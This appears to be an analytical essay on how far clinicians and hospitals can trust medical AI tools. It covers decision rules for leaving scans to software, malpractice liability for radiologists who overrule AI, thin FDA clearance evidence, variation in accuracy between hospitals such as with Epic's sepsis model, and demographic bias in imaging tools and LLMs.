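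A hospital can divide up the work in advance instead of relying on people to stay alert. The software might report the scans it scores as lowest risk without a radiologist. Radiologists could read scans of a kind the software was never tested on, such as those of children, without seeing any AI output. The hospital could use both for the rest. The MASAI trial similarly used the software's score to decide whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram, though it left no examination to the software alone.

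When a person and an AI both read an image, the order matters. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested an arrangement for photographs of the back of the eye in which AI replaces one of two independent readers and a person settles any disagreement. Compared with two human readers, it substantially reduced the human workload and kept accuracy comparable in selected settings. The human reader forms an opinion separately, so the software's answer can't sway it, and any disagreement gets another look. The arrangement is most useful where double reading is routine, as in clinical trials and research studies. In a clinic where one doctor reads each photograph, an AI reader would create disagreements to settle without removing a human reader.

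If roles are fixed in advance so that the software reads some scans alone, the hospital, rather than the radiologist, has to decide how much to trust it on those scans. The hospital has to decide this for thousands of patients at once, before any of them arrives. Radiologists still need a default for scans that they and the software both read.

### When to leave a case to the software

A hospital can set these roles by comparing costs. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, write the comparison in a general form. If the software handles a case alone, the expected cost is the expected cost of its errors. If a person reviews the case, the expected cost is that of the errors that remain after the review, plus the cost of the review itself. The rule is to leave a case to the software when

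expected error cost of the software alone < expected error cost after review + cost of the review

When the software clears a scan, the error to worry about is a missed clot. Suppose a miss counts as 1,000 units of loss and a review as 5, in money or any other unit that can measure both harm to patients and radiologists' time. The software's risk score divides the cleared scans into two groups.

| | Lowest-scoring scans | Higher-scoring scans |
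|---|---|---|
| Missed clots, software alone | 0.7% | 2.4% |
| Missed clots after review | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Cost per scan, software alone | 0.007 × 1,000 = 7 | 0.024 × 1,000 = 24 |
| Cost per scan with review | 0.004 × 1,000 + 5 = 9 | 0.012 × 1,000 + 5 = 17 |
| Cheaper choice | Software alone | Review |

If *m* is the software's miss rate, *r* the miss rate after review, *L* the cost of a miss and *c* the cost of a review, the software should work alone when *mL* < *rL* + *c*. Rearranging gives

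*m* − *r* < *c* / *L*

The right-hand side is 5/1,000, so review is worthwhile only if it lowers the miss rate by more than half a percentage point. Review lowers the miss rate by 0.3 points in the lowest-scoring group and by 1.2 points in the other.

Review makes even the lowest-scoring scans safer, so the decision doesn't depend on whether the software is better than a radiologist. If the hospital leaves those scans to the software, it accepts three more missed clots per 1,000 scans in exchange for 1,000 fewer reviews. That may be the right choice if the radiologists spend the time on patients who need it more, but the hospital should make it openly because patients' lives are at stake.

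The answer also depends on figures open to reasonable dispute. If a miss costs 2,000 units instead of 1,000, the lowest-scoring scans cost 14 with the software alone and 13 with review, so a radiologist should read them. Gao and colleagues note that the cost of consulting a specialist varies with workload and urgency. When one radiologist covers the whole hospital at night, a review might cost 15 units because other patients have to wait. Reviewing a higher-scoring scan would then cost 27, compared with 24 for the software alone. A complete calculation would also include false alarms, because reviewers sometimes report a clot that isn't there.

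The miss rates are even harder to estimate. Suppose a hospital checked 1,000 of its lowest-scoring scans against a good reference standard and found seven missed clots. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.3% to 1.4%. If the true rate were 1.4%, and review cut it to 0.4%, the hospital should review all of those scans. It would also have to learn how many of the misses its radiologists would have caught. Fixing roles therefore requires more local data than setting a default, and small hospitals, which already struggle to check a tool's accuracy, would find this even harder.

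The miss rate after review also depends on what the reviewer sees. Gao and colleagues call people "impressionable", meaning that their answers shift with how the software's advice is presented. They cite one study in which people did better when they knew the AI had passed a case to them but didn't see its prediction, and another in which changing the AI's displayed confidence changed people's judgements. In the example above, suppose radiologists who see the software's "no clot" tend to agree with it, so reviewing the higher-scoring scans lowers the miss rate only to 2.0%. Each reviewed scan would then cost 20 + 5 = 25, more than the 24 it costs without review. Hiding the software's answer might make review worthwhile.

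Gao and colleagues propose choosing the roles and the presentation together. Their method uses records of people working with AI to predict what would happen if a case were left to the software, or passed to a person with a given presentation and a given way of combining the two answers. It favours the option with the lowest expected cost. If the cost of a review changes, the hospital can enter the new figure without retraining the model. In tests that included records of radiologists using AI, the method matched or beat the alternatives they compared it with. However, it can learn only from presentations already tried, and tests on past records can't show how patients would fare.

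Doctors who prefer case-by-case judgement could object that a score-based rule ignores what they know about the patient. A patient with a swollen leg and recent surgery may have a low-scoring scan but a much higher risk of a missed clot than other patients with low scores. The hand-over rule can include such facts if they are in the patient's record. For facts that only the ordering doctor knows, a hospital could allow that doctor to request a human reading. These requests would use up some of the time saved, but they would let doctors act on what they know, which is the strongest argument for individual judgement.

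### What disagreeing with AI can cost a doctor

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, November 2026) reports on experiments in which mock jurors tended to side against radiologists who had disagreed with AI. Its main figures come from a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over an abnormality missed on a chest scan. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

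In the brain-bleed case, 56% sided with the patient when the scenario did not mention AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. In the chest case, where the patient died of lung cancer, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

Learning the AI's error rates made participants more lenient toward radiologists. When the AI and the radiologist had both missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third once participants knew how often the AI's negative outputs were wrong. Participants who knew how often the AI made mistakes were also less likely to rule against radiologists who had disagreed with it.

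The same team then tested whether the order of work matters. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes their second study, published in March 2026, in which 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after.

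These were short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides. The researchers used hypothetical cases because most malpractice claims settle out of court, and Bettelheim reports that there are few precedents involving AI. Every scenario concerned a real abnormality that the radiologist had missed, so the results can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alert and gave blood thinners to a patient who then bled. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes an older experiment on treatment advice with 2,000 US adults. That experiment suggested that doctors who accept AI's advice to depart from standard care may be safer from lawsuits than many people think.

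The experiments suggest that a radiologist risks more by dismissing an alert than by accepting it. The radiologist gains nothing by dismissing a false alert and could lose a lawsuit by dismissing a correct one. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," Grayson Baird, an author of both studies, told Penn State. Accepting a false alert often means only another scan or a follow-up appointment, and the patient bears the anxiety and much of the cost. A radiologist who thinks an alert is probably wrong may therefore order more tests.

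This weakens the argument that doctors should judge each output, and be free to overrule the software, because they answer for the decision. Answering for it also gives them a reason not to overrule an alert, even when their own judgement is sound. A right to override, such as the one in Article 14, doesn't remove that pressure. Known error rates might reduce it, because a radiologist who dismisses an alert could show a court that, say, three in ten alerts at that hospital are false. A default based on measured error rates may therefore protect doctors' independent judgement as well as guide it.

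A hospital that fixes roles in advance can reduce the pressure on its radiologists, for example by having them record an opinion before they see the AI's answer. The second reading adds to the review time in the hand-over rule, but it may be worthwhile for high-risk scans.

Letting the software work alone raises the question of who is responsible for its misses. *Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that hospitals, health systems, insurers and vendors should be responsible when the required use of an AI product leads to harmful errors. That would suit fixed roles, since the organisation that decided to do without a radiologist would answer for the decision. The public may disagree. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who noted that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or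 the health systems that adopted the technology. Until courts or legislators settle the matter, a hospital that stops its radiologists from reading low-risk scans can't promise them they won't be blamed for a clot the software missed.

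## How far a validation record predicts accuracy at another hospital

A radiologist whose hospital has never tested its lung-clot software has to rely on results from elsewhere. Supporters of published trials and advocates of local checks disagree about how much to trust those results. Part of this disagreement is about what the public record of a typical tool contains and how much a tool's accuracy changes from one hospital to another, both of which researchers can measure.

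### What the public record contains

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision to let a company sell a device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the summaries for 691 AI devices that reached the US market by July 2023, about three-quarters of them in radiology, and found that many of the summaries left out basic facts.

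| Information in the summary | Devices | Share of 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sample size | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 166 | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 152 | 22.0% |
| Test sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Positive predictive value | 43 | 6.2% |
| Patients' demographics | 31 | 4.5% |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 | 0.4% |

Only six devices had data from a randomised trial. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 45 of 300 scans showed a clot and the software found 40 of them, its measured sensitivity would be 89%, but the true figure could be from about 77% to 95%. That range applies only to the sites tested, and the median was four sites among the summaries that reported them.

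Someone may have run a test even if the summary doesn't mention it. The company may have shown the FDA more than the agency published, and 39% of the devices had at least one related journal article. But clinicians can't base their confidence on results they can't see. Summaries have improved since 2021, though only 36% of the newer ones report efficacy results.

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) did a similar count for every AI device on the FDA's list by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured outcomes such as death or serious illness. In radiology, three of 1,059 devices had a registered trial of any kind. The researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed trials that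 began after clearance. The true numbers are probably higher, but they would have to be many times higher for such trials to be common.

The lack of accuracy figures is a more serious problem than the lack of outcome trials for a clinician deciding how much to trust medical AI by default. Three-quarters of the summaries in Lin and colleagues' study included no sensitivity figure.

### Why FDA clearance is weak evidence of accuracy

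Of those 691 devices, 668 reached the market through 510(k) clearance. The company has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. Companies may submit accuracy tests as part of the comparison, but the process doesn't require independent clinical evidence for every new device.

The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older product, so small losses can build up along the chain. Suppose the first product finds 92% of clots, and each of the next four finds two percentage points fewer than the one before. A test on a few hundred scans could easily miss a difference that small, so every comparison would look acceptable, yet the last product would find only 84%. Lin and colleagues also cite research showing that a third of the AI devices cleared this way descend from devices that contained no AI.

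Clearance therefore means that the FDA judged the software comparable to an existing product, and a radiologist can't infer from it how often an alert is right. For lung-clot tools, estimates of this come from published studies such as those that DePry and colleagues pooled.

Devices that reach the market on thin evidence might be recalled more often because more of them are inaccurate. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, looked for this pattern among 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one.

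Much of that threefold difference may have other causes. Products that combine software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers estimated that a typical radiology device with both hardware and software had a 4.9% risk of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% risk with one. The uncertainty around each estimate was far larger than the gap between them.

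Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy, because few of the reasons Lin and colleagues list for them concern how often a diagnosis is right. The listed reasons include a short battery life, a probe handle that might crack, and software that could open the wrong patient's scan. A tool that works worse at one hospital than at others could stay on sale for years without a recall.

### How much accuracy varies between hospitals

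Some tools have a good published record. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) studied how well a model's record predicts its accuracy somewhere new, using a registry of models that predict outcomes in heart and vascular disease. They analysed the 469 models that had at least one external validation and complete data, with 1,603 validations in total.

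Two validations of the same model can give different results by chance, because each includes a limited number of patients. They can also differ because the model really is more accurate in one place than in the other. Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated that, for a typical model, the standard deviation of the real differences (τ) was about 0.055 on the AUROC scale.

This figure can be used to calculate a prediction interval, the range that should contain the model's AUROC at a new hospital 95% of the time:

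average AUROC ± 1.96 × √(*s*² + τ²)

Here *s* is the standard error of the average, which shrinks almost to zero with enough validations. But τ measures how much the hospitals differ, and no amount of testing at other hospitals can reduce it. If τ is 0.05, the interval can never be narrower than about 0.10 either side of the average. For a model with an average AUROC of 0.80, the interval for the next hospital will therefore span at least roughly 0.70 to 0.90.

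One analysis included 83 external validations of EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model whose risk estimates drifted far above the actual death rate. Together, the validations give a very precise estimate of its average AUROC, but the prediction interval for its AUROC at another hospital is still wide.

A difference of 0.10 can change how useful an alert is. The table below assumes that 10% of patients have the disease, that each hospital sets its threshold to give 90% specificity, and that the scores of patients with and without the disease follow bell curves of equal width.

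| AUROC at the hospital | Sensitivity | Positive outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 29% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 46% | 34% |
| 0.90 | 70% | 44% |

A clinician who knew only the average of 0.80 would expect about a third of positive outputs to be correct, but the share would be a quarter at some hospitals and nearly half at others.

Some of the variation can come from the patients rather than the model. An earlier version of the paper, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model* (2024), describes 158 validations of heart and vascular models on patients from clinical trials. The typical AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. About half of the fall came from the trial patients being more alike, and the rest came from the models fitting the new patients less well.

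### When a tool has only one or two validations

Half of the 469 models had a single external validation, and only 15% had five or more. One result can't show how much results vary, so the usual statistical methods set τ, the measure of that variation, to zero. The prediction interval then accounts only for chance and is far too narrow. Even with a few results, these methods often estimate τ as zero.

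Van Leeuwen and colleagues fill the gap with information from the other models. If most models' AUROCs vary by about 0.055 between settings, a new model's probably does too. The models' average AUROCs centre on 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so a first result far above 0.73 is probably partly luck, and the method moves the estimate part of the way back towards 0.73.

CRUSADE, a score that predicts major bleeding after a certain type of heart attack, is a useful example. Its first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. With the figures above, the calculation goes like this:

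1. The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.026. Combining that with the variation between settings gives √(0.026² + 0.055²), or about 0.061. This is how far a single result typically falls from a model's true average.
2. The method weighs the result of 0.82 against the general average of 0.73. The weights depend on the two standard deviations, 0.061 and 0.07, and come to about 57% and 43%. The new estimate of CRUSADE's average is 0.57 × 0.82 + 0.43 × 0.73, or 0.78.
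3. The standard deviation of that estimate is about 0.046. Adding the variation between settings again gives √(0.046² + 0.055²), or about 0.072, for the next hospital. The prediction interval is 0.78 ± 1.96 × 0.072, which is 0.64 to 0.92.

Eight more validations of CRUSADE followed, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.81. The original interval of 0.77 to 0.87 contained only two of them. The wider interval contained more, but three results still fell below it because CRUSADE's performance varies more than that of most models.

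For each model with at least two validations, Van Leeuwen and colleagues used the early validations to predict the result of the next one. Their 95% intervals contained the actual result almost 95% of the time, even with only one earlier validation. The usual methods came close to 95% only when a model had about five.

However many studies come from other hospitals, the AUROC at a new one remains uncertain, with a standard deviation of at least 0.05. With a local sample of 300 patients, 30 of whom have the disease, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.05 for an AUROC near 0.80. This sample should therefore get about as much weight as the whole published record. If the record averages 0.80 and the local sample gives 0.70, the best estimate for the hospital is about 0.75, with an interval of roughly 0.68 to 0.82.

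This weakens the objection that small hospitals can't learn much from their own patients. Thirty cases are too few on their own, well short of the 100 to 200 that Van Calster and colleagues suggest for a validation study. But combining the hospital's results with those from other hospitals gives a better default than either alone.

### What happened to the Epic sepsis model

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of models that predict sepsis and found an average AUROC of 0.913. That average is well established, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933. But the prediction interval, which estimates the range for a new setting, ran from 0.660 to 0.983, so a model could be nearly perfect there or not much use.

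That prediction interval is wider than van Leeuwen and colleagues' figures would suggest, partly because the 34 studies tested different models, so it includes differences between models as well as between hospitals. The average is also probably too high for routine care. Most of the studies were retrospective, several reused the same public datasets, and when a study tested several models, Lee and colleagues often used the best one. The interval suits a clinician who knows only that the hospital uses an AI sepsis model, since knowing which model it is allows a better prediction.

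The best-known sepsis prediction model comes from Epic, the hospital-records company, which released the first version in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic put the model's AUROC at 0.76 to 0.83. When University of Michigan researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold they used, the model caught a third of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of the stays, so a patient with an alert was less than twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient.

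The change of hospital doesn't explain all of that fall. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had defined the start of sepsis as the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already noticed. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in.

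In a study of nine hospitals in one network, the Epic sepsis model's accuracy varied widely, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. Their standard deviation is about 0.07, slightly more than van Leeuwen and colleagues found for a typical model. Each hospital had more than 30,000 admissions, so chance explains almost none of the variation. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Patel and colleagues pooled results from 11 sites, including these nine, and got an average AUROC of 0.65.

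In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different kind of model and can be tuned on each hospital's own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems that had tuned it this way (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare the sites, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

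| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Correct alerts | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four sites, where the old one had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84. Even after tuning, AUROC differs by 0.10 between the best and worst sites, and the site with the highest AUROC doesn't have the most reliable alerts. MetroHealth's model is better than Oregon's at separating patients with sepsis from those without it, but sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth, so a larger share of its alerts are false. Alert thresholds also differ between sites, so a score of 30 would trigger an alert in Michigan and Oregon but not at the other two.

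These figures exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arrival and did not yet have a blood count. Those patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

Published results vary partly because researchers define sepsis differently. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. They scored the same predictions against three common definitions and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. That spread is nearly as large as the one between Wong and colleagues' four sites. A clinician comparing two published figures should check that both used the same definition.

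It also matters whether the model warns staff before they suspect sepsis. Using the definition that had given 0.89, Dutta and colleagues found that the AUROC fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a clinician ordered a lactate test, a common early step. In a similar check, Wong and colleagues found a much smaller drop, with AUROCs still between 0.80 and 0.90. The difference is another reason for a hospital to look at its own results.

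An Epic spokesperson told the reporter Anuja Vaidya that the company already advises customers to validate and customise its sepsis model locally, and that most of the studies Patel and colleagues pooled were of older models. In August 2025, Epic said that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version of the model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A clinician who sees an Epic sepsis alert should find out which version produced it, because Wong and colleagues found that only 7% to 14% of the first version's alerts were correct.

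Some sepsis models vary less. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports AUROCs from 0.906 to 0.960 for the Sepsis Watch model at four sites in one community health system. These sites may have more in common than hospitals chosen at random, but such consistent results justify more confidence at a fifth site than Epic's first model ever did.

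### Whether imaging tools vary as much

Van Leeuwen and colleagues studied models that predict a patient's future from facts such as age and blood pressure, and the sepsis models work from hospital records. A lung-clot detector looks for something already present in an image, so its accuracy may vary between hospitals by a different amount. The registry has too few comparable validations of diagnostic models to settle this. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, a 2024 paper that used the same data, could compare 1,170 validations, only 16 of which tested diagnostic models.

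The paper gives a reason to expect the accuracy of diagnostic tools to vary less than that of predictive tools when the mix of patients changes. A clot causes the dark gap on the scan whether 5% or 30% of a hospital's patients have one. The software should therefore find about the same share of clots in both cases, although the share of its alerts that are correct will differ. Predictive tools use causes such as smoking to estimate the risk of a later heart attack, so their AUROC depends more on how much the patients differ from one another.

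This argument covers changes in patients but not in equipment or routines. The X-ray model for hip fractures that Van Calster and colleagues describe did little better than guessing once researchers had matched patients on details such as the type of scanner. An imaging tool that relies on such details could lose much of its accuracy at a hospital where they differ.

The interval of 0.10 either side also can't apply directly to the best imaging tools, because an AUROC can't exceed 1. Lee and colleagues dealt with this by calculating on the log-odds scale, which stretches out values close to 1. If an imaging tool averages 0.95 and varies as much on that scale as a typical heart model with an average of 0.80, its AUROC at a new hospital would be between about 0.91 and 0.97. At a specificity of 95%, and assuming the same bell curves as before, its sensitivity would range from about 60% to 85%.

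The two Aidoc studies in DePry and colleagues' review also differed widely in sensitivity, though their different reference standards may explain some of the gap. Running one version of the software at many hospitals, with the same experts checking all the scans, would show how much of the variation comes from the hospitals. A radiologist without such a study should treat the pooled figure as a starting point and expect the local one to differ, especially if the hospital's scanners or dye timing differ from those in the published tests.

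## How accuracy changes with the patients

A hospital's patients can differ from those in published tests in the share who have the disease (prevalence), in how severe or typical their cases are, and in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity, skin tone and other illnesses. The effect of prevalence can be calculated, but the effects of severity and personal characteristics have to be measured, and there is much less evidence on them than a clinician would want.

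### How common the disease is

A smaller share of a lung-clot tool's alerts are correct at a hospital where clots are rarer, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The table shows the size of this effect, calculated with Bayes' rule from the 88% sensitivity and 86% specificity that Soffer and colleagues found for older models, and the 92.5% sensitivity and 98.2% specificity that DePry and colleagues found for FDA-cleared tools.

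| Patients with a clot | Correct alerts, older models | Clots after a negative output, older models | Correct alerts, cleared tools | Clots after a negative output, cleared tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 0.7% | 73% | 0.4% |
| 15% | 53% | 2.4% | 90% | 1.3% |
| 30% | 73% | 5.6% | 96% | 3.2% |

At the first hospital, where 5% of patients have a clot, the older software flags 44 of the 50 patients in every 1,000 who have one, along with 133 who don't. At the second, where 30% have a clot, it flags 264 of the 300 who have one and 98 who don't. The software is the same, but about three in four alerts are false at the first hospital and about one in four at the second. Negative results are less reliable at the second hospital, where about 1 in 18 cleared patients has a clot, compared with about 1 in 140 at the first.

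The same arithmetic explains why a skin-cancer tool can look better in a study than in a clinic. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 64%. If half the lesions in a test set were cancers, about 72% of positive outputs would be correct. But NICE, which advises the National Health Service, reports in its guidance *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) that only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer in Britain turn out to be cancer. At that prevalence, about 14% of positive outputs would be correct.

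### How severe or typical the cases are

Lung-clot software should find the same share of clots at any prevalence only if the mix of clots is similar. Its sensitivity is an average over all patients with clots, from those with a large clot in a main artery to those with a tiny one in a small branch. If the software finds 98% of large clots and 75% of small ones, its sensitivity is 93% at a hospital where 80% of clots are large and 84% at one where only 40% are.

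Specificity is an average over the patients without a clot, so it depends on the mix of those patients. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of clot-free scans with old scars or badly timed dye, but only 1% of other clot-free scans. If the harder scans make up 10% of clot-free scans at one hospital and 40% at another, specificity is 98% at the first and 95% at the second. With clots in 15% of patients at both, about 90% of alerts are right at the first hospital and 76% at the second, even though the software performs the same at both hospitals on each kind of scan.

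Severity and prevalence can also change together. A hospital that scans patients at the slightest suspicion will find clots in a smaller share of them, and those clots will probably be smaller, so the AI's alerts will be less reliable for both reasons.

Researchers' choice of cases has the same effect. One of the six studies that DePry and colleagues pooled reported a specificity of 99.6% on 1,504 scans, but it excluded indeterminate cases. Radiologists most want help with those scans, and software probably makes the most mistakes on them. The figure is therefore little help in judging an alert on a dark spot that could be either a clot or badly timed dye.

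Dermatology has a similar problem. *Man, Machine, or Both?* points out that researchers have already selected, cropped and confirmed the lesions in a reader study, while a doctor in a clinic sees unselected lesions in poor light. Tjiu and Lu found an AUROC of 0.90 in specialist clinics, 0.85 in community care and 0.81 with smartphone images. Some of that decline probably comes from the cameras, so these figures don't show how much of it is due to the patients.

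Some developers say which cases their results cover. *Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* describes a model that tells two types of heart failure apart. Its developers built it using data from hospital patients with fluid in their lungs, and warn that the results may not apply to people with stable heart failure living at home.

### Gaps between groups of patients

A good overall figure can hide poor accuracy in one group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, calculate how poor it could be:

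lowest possible sensitivity in a group = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) / group's share of patients

Sensitivity can be much lower in one group of patients than it is overall. Across 27 studies, a widely tested chest X-ray product had an average sensitivity of 84%, and women made up 47% of the patients. Its sensitivity in women could be as low as 1 − 0.16/0.47, or 66%. For a group that makes up 14% of patients, it could be zero. These are lower limits, not estimates, because they assume that every missed case belongs to that one group. They also assume that the group's share of patients with the disease is the same as its share of all patients.

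Published results by group would narrow the range, but few exist. Walston and colleagues reviewed 545 studies of commercial radiology AI and found only 77 that gave both the number of patients in each group and the tool's accuracy for them. Only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Few of the FDA's published summaries even describe the patients' demographics. Many studies are also too small to measure accuracy in each group precisely. A study of tuberculosis software needs about 139 men and 139 women with the disease to measure a sensitivity near 90% to within five percentage points in each sex. If a tenth of those tested have the disease, the study must test about 2,800 people.

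Earlier chest X-ray models systematically underdiagnosed Black patients, according to research cited in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes tests that used one threshold for all patients. In these tests, the models' performance at detecting fluid around the lungs was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups.

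More recent work still finds gaps, but they can be hard to interpret. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) reports gaps in the area under the precision-recall curve of 1.6 points between the sexes, 4.1 between age groups and 8.7 between racial groups. This measure reflects how many cases a model finds and how many of its positive outputs are correct. It also rises with prevalence, which varied between the groups. For example, 18.3% of Black patients had an enlarged heart, compared with 11.5% of White patients, so a model that guessed at random would score about seven points higher for Black patients on that condition. A racial gap on this measure therefore doesn't show by itself that a model works worse for any group.

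The difference in prevalence affects how much clinicians should trust an output. Suppose a tool detects enlarged hearts with 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both Black and White patients. A positive output would be right about 66% of the time for Black patients and 53% of the time for White patients.

Whether a model counts as biased can also depend on how bias is measured. *Machine learning evaluation of pneumonia severity* compared nine models on chest X-rays from 814 patients with COVID-19. The second-ranked model showed no gaps between patient groups on two measures of error rates, but its agreement with radiologists' scores differed significantly between groups.

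The evidence in skin disease is clearer. Six studies in Tjiu and Lu's review reported results by skin tone. The AUROC was 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III (lighter skin) and 0.82 for types IV to VI (darker skin). If the scores follow bell curves of equal width and each group has a threshold that gives 90% specificity, the software would find about 67% of cancers in lighter skin and 51% in darker skin. Some groupings may be approximate, because Tjiu and Lu accepted descriptions such as "dark skin" when a study had not recorded the Fitzpatrick type.

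There may be too little evidence to show whether an individual product works equally well for all patients. DERM is a British tool that assesses skin lesions from magnified photographs. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* reports that in its first three months at a hospital in North West England, DERM had a sensitivity of 95.3%, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists, though a smaller share of its positive outputs were correct. But a draft of the national guidance, NICE's *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), noted that only about 3% of the data came from people with black or brown skin.

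The final guidance lets DERM clear benign lesions on its own, but recommends that a health professional review the result when the patient has black or brown skin. NICE kept that recommendation in March 2026. The limited data suggest that DERM is accurate for these patients too. I still think the extra review is right, because a wrong all-clear could delay cancer treatment. The reviewing clinician should treat DERM's accuracy in darker skin as uncertain rather than poor.

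### Whether LLM recommendations change with the patient's background

Researchers can test a large language model (LLM) for bias by changing the patient's background but not the medical facts. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a test of nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, which produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models advised CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that they also recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times more often for patients labelled LGBTQIA+ than for other groups.

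In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran 500 emergency cases through GPT-5 and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case that gave the patient one of several LGBTQIA+ labels.

Studies of race and sex in narrower tasks have found much smaller differences or none. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models in 24 configurations on 56 pain cases. Of 1,386 comparisons between patients of different races and sexes, none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Differences in pain ratings were too small to matter. The opioid results are less certain because the first part of the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Opioid recommendations varied far more between models. For the same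 White male patients, the share of responses recommending the higher dose ranged from 6% to 93%.

That correction matters because some comparisons will look significant by chance. In *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*, Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 286 published radiology cases, changing the patient's race and sex. They made 216 comparisons by race without a correction, and cite the ten significant differences they found as evidence that the models were biased. At the usual 5% level, about 11 would be significant even if race had no effect.

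LLMs also change their answers when nothing about the patient changes. Young and Matthews cite a study in which a clinical LLM chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs, and in 17.9% of pairs for decisions about controlled drugs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that adding a demographic label changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers, but some of those answers might have changed on a second run anyway. The labels were also deliberately artificial, so the figure doesn't show how often demographic details change answers in practice.

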